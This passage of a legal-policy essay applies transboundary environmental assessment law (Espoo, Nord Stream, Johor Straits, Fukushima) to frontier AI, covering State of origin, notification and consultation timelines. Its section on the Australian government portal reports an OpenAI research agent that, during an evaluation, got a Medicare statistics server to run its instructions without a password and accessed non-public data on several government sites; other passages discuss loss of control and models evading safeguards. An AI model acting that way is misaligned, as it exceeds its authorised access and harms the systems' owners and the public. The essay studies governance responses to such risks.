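Cashmore and colleagues conclude that assessment typically leads to small adjustments to a project and seldom affects matters such as its location. This is discouraging for a neighbouring state, which often has the most to gain from a different site. They also see some evidence that assessment deters the worst proposals, though they doubt the effect can be measured accurately.

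The studies contain little about foreigners, and officials have less reason to please them than to please local residents. Domestic results may therefore overstate how much assessment helps neighbouring states.

The periodic reviews of the Espoo Convention do not fill this gap. UNECE (2008) based its review of 2003–2005 on the parties' answers to a questionnaire, and the United Nations did the same for 2016–2018. Governments can usefully report how they notify each other, but they have little reason to volunteer that a consultation changed nothing. They also negotiate the text of the reviews. According to the Council of the European Union, the EU asked in June 2026 for different wording of an addition that Belarus had proposed to the draft eighth review, because it feared that the Belarusian version could be used to justify poor implementation.

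### Rules, information and pressure

Scholars disagree about how assessment could change a project. The simplest account is that officials choose badly because they lack information, which an assessment supplies. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) report the standard criticism that this account leaves out politics. A minister who has promised 3,000 jobs may understand the risk to the neighbouring state's drinking water and still approve the plant.

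Knox (2002), in *The Myth and Reality of Transboundary Environmental Impact Assessment*, gives a second account, based on legal rules. He argues that transboundary assessment treaties mainly extend to foreigners the protection that domestic assessment laws already give to residents. International lawyers commonly say that customary law forbids cross-border pollution and that states sign these treaties to obey it, but Knox considers this largely a myth. If he is right, a neighbour should expect fair treatment from an assessment but not a guarantee against harm, since domestic assessment gives residents no such guarantee.

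Rules still matter on this view, because governments did not extend the protection to other countries unprompted. Knox cites a 1996 collection of laws from twenty African countries, only four of which had provisions on effects abroad. France and the Netherlands had assessment laws early but added such provisions only in the early 1990s, under a European directive.

The Canadian legal scholar Neil Craik puts more weight on the exchanges between officials, who repeatedly have to justify their plans to each other in terms that both sides accept. Over time, they may come to treat the other country's environment as a normal consideration. This could explain how a procedure with weak sanctions has any effect. It is also very difficult to test, because officials write similar letters whether they have changed their minds or only learned the right vocabulary.

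Kersten, in *Rethinking Transboundary Environmental Impact Assessment*, identifies three outside supports for an assessment system, namely political accountability, substantive environmental law and a right to sue, and compares each at home and abroad. People across a border usually have less of all three. This seems the most useful of the accounts because it predicts where assessment will fail. Officials can safely disregard a study if the people it concerns can neither vote against them nor take them to court.

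### The Nord Stream pipelines

The first Nord Stream project laid two parallel gas pipes about 1,220 kilometres across the Baltic from Russia to Germany, passing through Finnish, Swedish and Danish waters. Consultation began more than three years before pipe-laying, which started in April 2010. The developer submitted its assessment programme to the Finnish authorities in November 2006, according to the Uusimaa Regional Environment Centre's *Statement on Environmental Impact Assessment Programme* (2007).

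In August 2007 the company moved the pipeline route from the south to the north of the Danish island of Bornholm, according to the environmental network CCB (2009). It later went back to a southern route, and the pipes were built there. Denmark and Poland had not yet settled their sea border in that area, so the company had a reason to alter the route that was unrelated to its neighbours' comments.

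Estonia sent Finland four letters about shortcomings in the assessment of the Nord Stream pipeline between June and November 2009, according to EWR Online's *Ministry of the Environment presented Estonia's position to Finland* (2009). The last was dated 2 November. Finland Abroad's *Finnish Government grants consent for Nord Stream’s offshore gas pipeline project* reports that Finland consented on 5 November. Estonia had more influence over its own seabed. Langlet notes in *Nord Stream, the Environment and the Law* that after Estonia refused to let the company survey its waters for a later extension, every remaining corridor avoided them.

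Langlet also explains why a government that opposes a pipeline for security reasons has an incentive to give environmental reasons for moving it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has full control only in its territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out. On the continental shelf beyond, it may obstruct a pipeline only through reasonable measures against pollution or to protect its own use of the shelf's resources.

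The second project, Nord Stream 2, is the clearest example of an assessment affecting a route. The company first applied to Denmark in 2017 for a route through territorial waters, where the foreign ministry had to approve it, and later for one north-west of Bornholm on the continental shelf. In March 2019 Danish officials asked it to study a third route, to the south-east, which they could do because the border with Poland was about to be settled (Danish Energy Agency's *Assessment of the environmental and safety aspects*). The agency preferred the south-eastern route mainly because of shipping and protected nature areas. The company had offered two versions, 147 and 164 kilometres long, and the agency approved the shorter on 30 October 2019 (Danish Energy Agency's *Permit for the Nord Stream 2 project is granted*).

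The comparison of routes clearly mattered, but a domestic regulator made it, and there is little sign that foreign objections prompted it. When the Estonian Fund for Nature wrote that the new route did nothing about the project's conflict with climate goals, the Danish Energy Agency answered that the comment was not relevant to environmental effects in Estonia. By then the company had already laid 2,100 kilometres of pipe in Russian, Finnish and Swedish waters, according to DW's *Denmark permits Nord Stream 2 segment* (2019). Denmark could still choose the route of the remaining section, but a refusal would have left a mostly finished pipeline unusable. Nord Stream 2 never delivered gas commercially, because Germany suspended its certification in February 2022 over Russia's actions towards Ukraine.

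### Land reclamation in the Straits of Johor

Singapore was reclaiming land at both ends of the Straits of Johor, which separate it from Malaysia. Malaysia complained that the works altered currents, stirred up sediment and hurt its fishermen. Malaysia began an arbitration in July 2003 and in September asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to suspend the reclamation until the arbitrators could act.

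The tribunal unanimously declined to stop the works, but it noted that Singapore had not assessed the works' effects in Malaysian waters. On 8 October 2003 it ordered the two governments to appoint a group of independent experts to study those effects within a year and propose ways to deal with them. Meanwhile, it barred Singapore from reclaiming land in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the sea.

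The experts reported in November 2004, and the governments signed a settlement in April 2005. Singapore agreed to change the final shoreline of one area at the island of Pulau Tekong and to pay Malaysian fishermen 374,400 ringgit, then about $100,000. Both governments agreed to monitor the straits through a joint committee, and Malaysia ended the case.

This is good evidence that a joint study can change a project, because the study came before a specific alteration to the design, though most of the reclamation went ahead. Singapore had also told the tribunal that it would take no irreversible step in the disputed area before the experts reported, so the design could still be changed. It is weaker evidence that the tribunal's order made the difference, because Singapore had accepted the idea of a joint study by the time of the hearing and might have reached a similar settlement without the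 order.

### The release of treated water from Fukushima

The tsunami of March 2011 wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and its operator, TEPCO, has had to deal with contaminated water ever since. Filters remove most radioactive substances from the water but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. On 13 April 2021 Japan decided to dilute the treated water and release it into the Pacific over several decades. China, South Korea and several Pacific island states objected. Japan briefed foreign governments but did not seek their consent.

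TEPCO published its first radiological assessment in November 2021, seven months after the decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the plans at Japan's request, and TEPCO revised its assessment during the review. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the discharge was consistent with international safety standards and would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. It did not review how Japan justified choosing the sea over other options, because Japan asked for the review only after making the choice.

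The release began on 24 August 2023, and China banned Japanese seafood the same day. In September 2024 the two countries announced an understanding that allowed China and other states to take part in wider monitoring under the IAEA, including by taking their own samples. China resumed some imports in June 2025, then halted them again in November during a quarrel over Taiwan.

The neighbours obtained monitoring, but the water still goes into the sea. If the IAEA is right about the risk, that result is defensible, and independent sampling was the most valuable thing they could have gained. But China obtained its wider role in monitoring after imposing a trade ban, a form of pressure that few Pacific island states could apply.

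### What a state obtains when another skips a step

Under the general law on state responsibility, a state that is breaking an obligation must stop and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, for example by acknowledging the breach. None of these is a good remedy for a failure to consult. Talks held after a dam is full cannot give the neighbour back its chance to influence the design, and that chance is hard to price.

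The usual remedy for breaching these procedures is a declaration of the breach, which is all Argentina obtained over the Uruguayan pulp mills. Nicaragua sought restoration and compensation over Costa Rica's road, but the International Court of Justice held that declaring the breach was enough satisfaction for the missing assessment, since Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. In 2018 the Court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica $378,890.59 for damage and expenses on the disputed wetland, but that award was for unlawful activities on Costa Rican territory, not for a failure to assess or consult.

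A state can ask for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect its rights until the final judgment. It normally has to show that irreparable harm could occur before then. In July 2006 the Court refused by 14 votes to 1 to suspend construction of the Uruguayan mills, because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat. The Law of the Sea tribunal has been more willing to order provisional measures, but in the Johor case it ordered the states to cooperate and did not halt the work.

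Orders to stop building are rare. In 2011 an arbitral tribunal barred India from erecting permanent works on the bed of the Kishenganga river that might prevent the restoration of its full flow to Pakistan. The tribunal's 2013 final award let India divert water for a power station but required India to leave at least 9 cubic metres a second in the river. Pakistan won that minimum because the Indus Waters Treaty gave it substantive rights and compulsory arbitration, not because India had skipped a procedural step. India has declared the treaty to be in abeyance since April 2025.

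Domestic courts can be more forceful. Knox points out that federal judges in the United States may halt a project whose assessment breaks the procedural rules, although the Supreme Court told them in 2025 to defer more to the agencies. He found in 2002 that most other countries were reluctant to give their courts similar powers. For a foreign resident with standing to sue, a national court may therefore offer more than any international court.

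### Which conditions go with real changes

The cases differ in whether a change was still cheap and whether outside experts took part.

| Case | Was a change still cheap? | Outside experts | What the neighbours obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Lanoux | Yes, France had not yet diverted any water | None with real influence | The return of all the water |
| Straits of Johor | Yes, in one unfinished area | A joint group | A new shoreline, compensation and monitoring |
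| Nord Stream 2 in Denmark | Yes, for the route | None needed | Little, as the Danish regulator moved the route for its own reasons |
| Fukushima | No, in Japan's view | The IAEA, after the decision | Monitoring |
| Bystroe Canal | No, the first phase was complete | An inquiry commission | A favourable opinion, and a new assessment many years later |

Timing and cost are the best-supported explanations. Each physical change came while the State of origin could still alter the design without abandoning the project. The Danish survey also supports this, since half of its projects changed before the developer applied. But developers revise most plans early, with or without an assessment, so some of those changes are weak evidence.

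Neutral experts seem to help only when something is left to decide. The inquiry commission on the Bystroe Canal was unanimous but had almost no effect on the works, whereas the experts in the Johor case could recommend a different shoreline for land that Singapore had not finished reclaiming. Neutral experts can also make a concession easier to defend at home, because a minister can say she followed the science rather than giving in to a neighbour.

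A continuing relationship probably matters as well, but its effect seems to depend on whether each government needs something from the other at the time. A treaty on impact assessment cannot create that need. Singapore bought much of its water from Malaysia, and France and Spain had other rivers to share. Ukraine and Romania are also neighbours, as are Japan and China, but that does not seem to have been enough.

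This evidence is thin because five hand-picked cases cannot separate the effects of early timing, a cheap alternative, neutral experts and a continuing relationship, which can occur in sixteen combinations. The surveys are larger, but they measure opinions about domestic projects. Better data would not be expensive to collect. For every project, disputed or not, the parties to the Espoo Convention could require the State of origin to file the design it had when it notified its neighbours and the design it finally approved. Researchers could then count the changes and check which ones the neighbours had asked for.

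## Which state answers for an AI system, and which states it endangers

A nuclear reactor stands in one country, so it is clear which government should assess it and warn neighbouring states. An AI company can train a model in two countries, direct the work from a third and sell access worldwide. To apply the ILC articles to such a model, a lawyer must first show that they cover AI at all, then identify the State of origin and the affected states.

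### One model and five countries

Suppose a company headquartered in state A trains a frontier model in data centres in B and C, while its engineers work in D. The company then copies the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, to servers in E, and people all over the world use the model online.

The clearest test is territory, which the International Law Commission calls the dominant criterion and treats as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. The computers that train the model are in B and C, so both are States of origin, even though the company is foreign and each hosts only part of the work. D's position is less certain because it depends on whether engineers who direct a computation from another country count as carrying it out. The definition of a State of origin also mentions activities "planned" in its territory, but this probably refers to activities that have not started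 yet, so A would not qualify merely because the directors approved the model there.

A is more clearly a State of origin through jurisdiction, because international law lets a state regulate its own companies. B and C still have their duties. Where several states have jurisdiction over an activity, the Commission expects each to comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly. For example, A could order the company to test the model while B licensed the data centre. If A and B made competing claims to regulate the data centre in B, B's claim would prevail because it rests on territory.

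B may know how much electricity the data centre uses but not what the model can do, since the test results are in A and D. That ignorance would not necessarily excuse B, which could make disclosure a condition of the data centre's permit. A joint assessment led by A would be more efficient, but the ILC articles do not say which of several States of origin should lead, so each may wait for the others.

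A would have "control" in the relevant sense if its army occupied the region of C where the computers stood. The term does not refer to a company's power over its data centres. The Commission also applies it to short interventions. If A's intelligence service hacked into the data centre in C and took over the training, A would have to meet the obligations, provided C could show that it had effectively lost jurisdiction over the activity.

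### From training to release

The State of origin changes as the company moves from training the model to using it and releasing it.

| Stage | Clearest State of origin by territory | What that state can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training | B and C | The training |
| Internal use | Wherever the company runs the model | The model's access to the internet, or all use of it |
| Release as a service | E, where the servers stand | A user's access, or the whole service |
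| Release of the weights for download | The state from which the company publishes them, then every state where someone runs a copy | Publication, but afterwards only the copies on its own territory |

If a company connects a model to the internet for an internal test, the model can reach computers in other countries before its public release. Such internal use is easy to overlook because the public cannot yet reach the model. A government that screened models only when they were about to be released to the public would miss it.

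When the company offers the model as a service, it keeps the weights and can close a user's account. If a user in state F uses the model against a hospital in state G, state F must deal with the user, and state E must deal with the service. State A can still give orders to the company.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers, and neither the company nor the State of origin can recall the copies. One activity becomes thousands, in countries whose governments may not know that anyone there is running the model. A State of origin that wants to prevent harm abroad therefore has to act before publication. Moving from a hosted service to open weights probably also counts as a major change that needs a new authorisation, since it may increase the risk.

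An advantage of open release for affected states is that their own experts can test the model instead of relying on the company's summary. But they can do this only when it is too late to ask for changes. The company could give them the same access earlier, in confidence.

### Whether the harm is physical

The ILC articles require physical consequences that arise "in response to a natural law" and not from "an intervening policy decision". They therefore cover a weapons depot's explosions but not the use of its weapons in war. Some AI disasters meet this requirement much more easily than others.

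Helping someone make a pathogen does not fit well under a rule that covers only harm from an activity's physical consequences. Suppose a model explains how to make a virus more contagious, and a user follows the instructions and releases the virus. The deaths are as physical as any from a reactor, but the model produced only text, and the user chose to act on it. If harm caused in this way were covered, a state might also have to notify its neighbours of a university course in virology. Someone who wants the rule to cover such models could answer that a model gives individual help to far more people than a course does. That is a good reason to think the model is more dangerous, but it does not make the consequences more physical.

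A cyberattack on a power grid is harder to classify. If the heating fails in winter, people may die of cold, so the harm is physical even though the attack was carried out in code. The legal answer may depend on who chose the target. A criminal who orders a model to attack the grid uses it much as a government uses a weapon. But if the model attacks the grid as a step in some unrelated task, no human decision comes between running the system and the harm, and the case is more like an explosion at the depot.

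Loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it, fits best because nobody has decided to cause the harm. The Commission asks only for a consequence that "does or may arise" from the activity, not for a complete theory of how it arises. This answers the possible objection that nobody can name the natural law that would make a model escape, whereas explosives obey known chemistry.

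A more general argument for coverage is that the Commission meant the physical test to exclude monetary and socio-economic policies, and training a model is not such a policy. A criminal's choice is not naturally called a "policy decision" either. The argument against coverage is that the Commission wanted to keep the subject manageable and required the activity itself to have a physical quality, while most of a model's danger lies in the information it produces. If information counted whenever someone might act on it, the test would exclude very little.

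The case for coverage is therefore reasonable for systems that act by themselves and weak for systems that only give advice, but the same model often does both. A government that had to assess a model because it might escape control would probably learn about its other dangers too, though it might not have to tell anyone about them.

### Routes that avoid the physical test

A state that cannot rely on the ILC articles could turn to the broader duty of due diligence in customary law. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This rule does not mention physical consequences. But an affected state would have to show that the other government knew of the danger, and the rule sets no waiting period.

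Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, rely on human rights law instead. They start from the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but generally accept that the probability is above zero. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and applies to this risk. Since the right to life requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them, they conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk.

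Under this argument, nobody has to prove a physical link or identify a particular affected state. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact content of the precautionary principle is still debated. A probability above zero is also a very low threshold, because few new technologies could be proved incapable of causing a disaster. The argument therefore needs a test of how plausible the danger is, such as the "plausible indications" that trigger an assessment under the Institute of International Law's resolution on the high seas and the atmosphere. The argument is also less useful to a worried foreign government than the ILC articles would be, because a duty to regulate AI does not by itself entitle that government to consultations, test results or a standstill.

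### Which states to warn

Suppose A's regulator estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will cause a deadly grid failure in another country. If 190 countries are equally likely to be the victim, each faces a chance of about 1 in 190,000. The total risk is still 1 in 1,000. If A argued that each country's risk was too small to make it an affected state, A would be avoiding the duty to notify only because the danger was spread across so many countries.

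AI is an easier case than climate change in one respect, because one model could cause a disaster by itself. But it is difficult to predict where the disaster would happen.

Sometimes the regulator can narrow the list of endangered countries. If tests show that the model can break into one brand of grid control software, the countries that use the software are the most exposed. If A learns this only after approving the model, it must still warn them. The regulator can't narrow the list for a dangerous pathogen or a loss of control over the model, because either could affect every country.

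Sending the full technical file to 190 governments could help an attacker. A state could instead warn them all in general terms and give the details only to those that need them. Under Article 4 of the ILC articles, states are to seek the assistance of competent international organisations as necessary, and such an organisation could pass on the general warning.

### The Australian government portal

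In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, opened non-public files on an Australian government website. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI had asked this one to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to make the server behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, carry out its instructions without a password.

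The dates in the table come mainly from government emails and messages released on 23 November, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
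| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs Australia's digital intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

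OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company documented it. The Australian government took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Uruguay made a similar excuse in *Pulp Mills*, but the Court held that a first warning does not need a complete study.

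OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned it is "better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. This is a serious problem for any procedure in which an affected state has to ask for information, because a government cannot document its suspicions about an intrusion it has not noticed.

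The extent of the activity also took time to emerge. In September, ministers named three other government websites that the agents had visited and said those visits were entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

The United States was a State of origin because it had authority over OpenAI, and also because of territory if the agent ran on computers there. But the breach would probably not have triggered the ILC articles, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, the Australian government called the effects minor, and nobody suffered physical harm. If the articles had applied, OpenAI's email would not have discharged the American government's duty to notify, just as the pulp companies' messages did not discharge Uruguay's.

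The incident matters more for what governments can now foresee. A properly informed observer knows that an agent looking for statistics may break into a foreign government's computer, and the next system it enters could control a power grid. A state that screens a similar agent can no longer call this risk unforeseeable.

The Australian government has published little from its official review about the breach itself. On 10 November it released and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the full report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. It remained unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

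Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the Australian government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that companies currently decide whether to tell a government, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The legislation's standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

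Australia would thus get warnings directly from foreign companies, without waiting for their governments to act. This may work for a country whose customers the companies want to keep. A small, poor country has less bargaining power, and even Australia would struggle to enforce such a rule against someone abroad who had downloaded a model's weights and did no business in Australia.

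## How notification and assessment could work for frontier AI

Like Australia's planned law, most existing rules on frontier AI require a company to inform a regulator but do not require the regulator to inform foreign governments. A country without such a regulator may therefore learn about a dangerous model only when the public does.

### What companies must tell regulators

Under article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission if its general-purpose model has "systemic risk", meaning that it is powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. The company has two weeks to notify the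 Commission after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it learns that the model will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends.

The company must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can order it to withdraw the model from the EU market. These duties apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. Because the Commission acts for 27 countries, notifying it partly replaces notifying each of them through diplomatic channels. But a company that uses a model only internally may fall outside the Act, even though an agent running on that model could break into a computer in France.

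American state laws focus on incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including the theft of a model's weights and loss of control, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the EU rules may not cover. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within about 72 hours.

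The federal government asks for less. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. GCSP notes that the order rejects mandatory licensing. Neither the order nor the state laws entitle a foreign government to see what American officials learn.

### What governments have agreed to tell each other

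The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first binding treaty on the risks of AI. Article 16 requires each party to have measures for assessing and reducing those risks. The parties must also report to each other on how they carry out the convention, and exchange useful information "as appropriate". However, they do not have to notify each other about any particular model. The convention also mostly excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would rarely apply to a training run. Druzin and colleagues add that the convention does not specifically address the risk of human extinction.

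The United States and China have come closer to a duty to warn. Their first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. American participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). But that November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They again discussed an emergency channel in May 2026, after the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities.

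On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, but kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, both governments announced "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two announcements are nearly identical, apart from the American text using "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI".

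The plan for a US-China AI incident channel leaves out details the channel would need to work. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked, before the leaders met again in November, what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. He points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can only pass on warnings it has received.

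After the November meeting Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what they would contain or when they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

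The channel is closer to the duty to report emergencies in article 17 of the ILC articles than to the duty of prior notification in article 8. China would learn if an American AI agent had escaped, but not that a company was about to train one. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. That would help each government assess its own models, but neither would learn about the other's.

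### Proposals for duties between states

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention, a treaty that begins with general obligations and leaves much of the detail to later protocols. They warn that many such treaties have been ineffective, so they recommend a hybrid, with a wide scope but specific duties from the start on matters where states already agree. A duty to notify could go into the main treaty and the computing threshold into a protocol, which states could revise as the technology changed. Revisions would have to take effect much faster than the Basel Convention's ban on waste exports, which took 24 years to enter into force.

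GCSP describes a plan by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for a narrower global compact. It would cover models that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations to train and have abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Developers would test the models before deployment and report serious incidents, perhaps within 72 hours.

Regulators could also rely on each other's work. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests that Britain accept credible safety assurances from foreign regulators but keep the power to act directly in an emergency. The proposed law would apply to foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. The British government has not yet introduced the bill.

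Robert Trager, who co-wrote that paper, proposed an international certification body with other colleagues in 2023. The body would certify states' regulation of AI, much as international auditors review aviation authorities' oversight, and members would refuse to trade in certain AI products with uncertified states. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, published a stricter draft treaty. It would require states to declare training runs above 10²² operations to an international body in advance, and would ban runs above 10²⁴.

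The least demanding precedent comes from arms control. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of every long-range ballistic missile launch. A similar agreement on AI could require notice of when and where a large training run will start and how much computing power it will use.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who receives what | Can others refuse? |
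|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Set in the treaty or a protocol | Set in the treaty or a protocol | Only if states agree to it |
| Global compact | Computing and capability | Incident reports, with the recipient still to settle | No |
| Mutual assurances | A model that could harm another country | Safety assurances, from one regulator to another | In emergencies, through national law |
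| Certification body | A state's regulation of AI | Evidence of good regulation, to the body | They can refuse trade |
| Treaty with declared runs | 10²² operations | Advance declarations, to an international body | The treaty itself bans larger runs |
| Launch-style notice | A planned run above a set size | Date, place and size, to other governments | No |

The certification body could put strong pressure on a state that wants to sell AI abroad, but none on a state that only wants to use its models at home. The draft treaty would cover both, but its limit is so low that it would ban every new frontier model. Governments that joined would therefore have to give up developing the technology further.

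### One training run from start to finish

Suppose a company in state A plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, training takes about 58 days. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after 28 hours and California's threshold of 10²⁶ on the twelfth day. State A has agreed to follow the steps of the ILC articles, with shorter periods.

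The first decision is what should trigger the procedure. Computing power should trigger the first notice, because it is the only one of the usual measures that the company knows before training. But it is a crude measure, because better methods let a later company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. Capability is what matters to other countries, but nobody can test for it until at least part of the training is complete. Intended use is not very informative for a general-purpose model, because the same model can write poems and attack power grids. It becomes useful later, when the company decides to connect the model to the internet or publish its weights.

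The first assessment takes place before the model exists, so the company reports the computing power it plans to use, its previous model's test results, its protections against theft, the points at which it will pause to test, and the results that would make it stop. Pausing matters because, as Kierans and colleagues argue, a model may already pose systemic risks during training, as it develops abilities that could help it deceive people or evade safeguards.

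The second assessment comes before internal use. Kierans and colleagues cite the concern that companies may use their best models internally for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight. The third comes before public release and differs from the second because it also covers the danger from millions of users, some of them hostile.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January | State A sends the first assessment to all states through a secretariat, and they have 13 weeks to reply |
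| 5 April | Training begins |
| 2 June | Training ends, and two weeks of testing begin |
| 16 June | State A sends the second assessment and waits two weeks |
| 30 June | Internal use begins, without access to the internet |
| 28 July | State A sends the third assessment and waits 30 days |
| 27 August | The company releases the model as an online service |

In June the tests show that the model can break into a brand of software that controls power grids in eleven countries. State A tells all governments that the model has serious hacking abilities but gives the details only to those eleven. This follows the rule in the ILC articles that the State of origin must forward relevant data as they become available.

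The eleven governments ask for consultations. They want the company to hold the model back until every utility has repaired its software, which would take five months. The company objects that its competitors will have released similar models by then. The governments compromise. The software's manufacturer gets the model at once, to find and fix the worst flaws, and the company blocks hacking requests from the public until the eleven countries report that their utilities are ready. State A could have licensed the release without this agreement, but it would have had to show that it took the eleven countries' interests into account.

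After the release, state A reports serious incidents within 72 hours, even if the company is still investigating. It also requires a new assessment if the company wants to publish the weights or give the model much wider permissions. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital's government would hear about it within three days, compared with the 83 days Australia waited.

### Six months or seven weeks

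Article 8 of the ILC articles gives affected states up to six months to reply. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into an index of models' capabilities. Between February 2024 and June 2026, models led that index for a median of roughly seven weeks, so a six-month wait would last nearly four times as long as the median lead.

If state A had to wait six months before internal use and another six before release, its company would have to wait a year to release a finished model. At the recent pace, the lead would change about seven times in that year. The company would probably move its next training run to a country that had not accepted the procedure. In the timetable above, the two waits after training total 44 days, slightly less than the median length of a lead.

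The comparison supports AI companies less than they might like, because the index measures who is ahead, not whether a model is safe. Losing the lead is a commercial cost, like the revenue a utility loses while a neighbouring state studies its reactor, and a state that values safety could reasonably accept it. But the cost affects whether governments will agree to the procedure, and a long delay in one country does little for safety if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

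A long reply period delays the company much less before training than after it, because the company needs months to assemble chips and data anyway. State A could therefore allow the full six months if the notice went out early enough, though other governments would have the least information at that stage. After training they would have test results but only a few weeks to study them, which is hard for a ministry with two AI specialists. A shared panel of experts could read the file for the smaller states, and state A could agree in advance to extend the wait if the tests found a specific danger such as the flaw in the grid software.

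### Secrets and rivals

Other governments can judge the danger without the weights, the training code or the list of data. Companies will object that notification gives away trade secrets, but the objection is weak for most of what the procedure requires. The usual methods of limited disclosure would protect the test results. Some security information is harder to share, because any of the eleven governments could leak a description of exactly how the model enters the grid software. Triolo told VOA that the durability of the US–China channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

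Even a redacted notice would also tell a rival government that a large model is coming and roughly when. China might respond to an American notice by speeding up its own programme or trying harder to steal the weights. It could also ask for long consultations merely to slow the company down. American officials face similar suspicion from China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". New chip controls are unlikely to have reduced that suspicion. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met.

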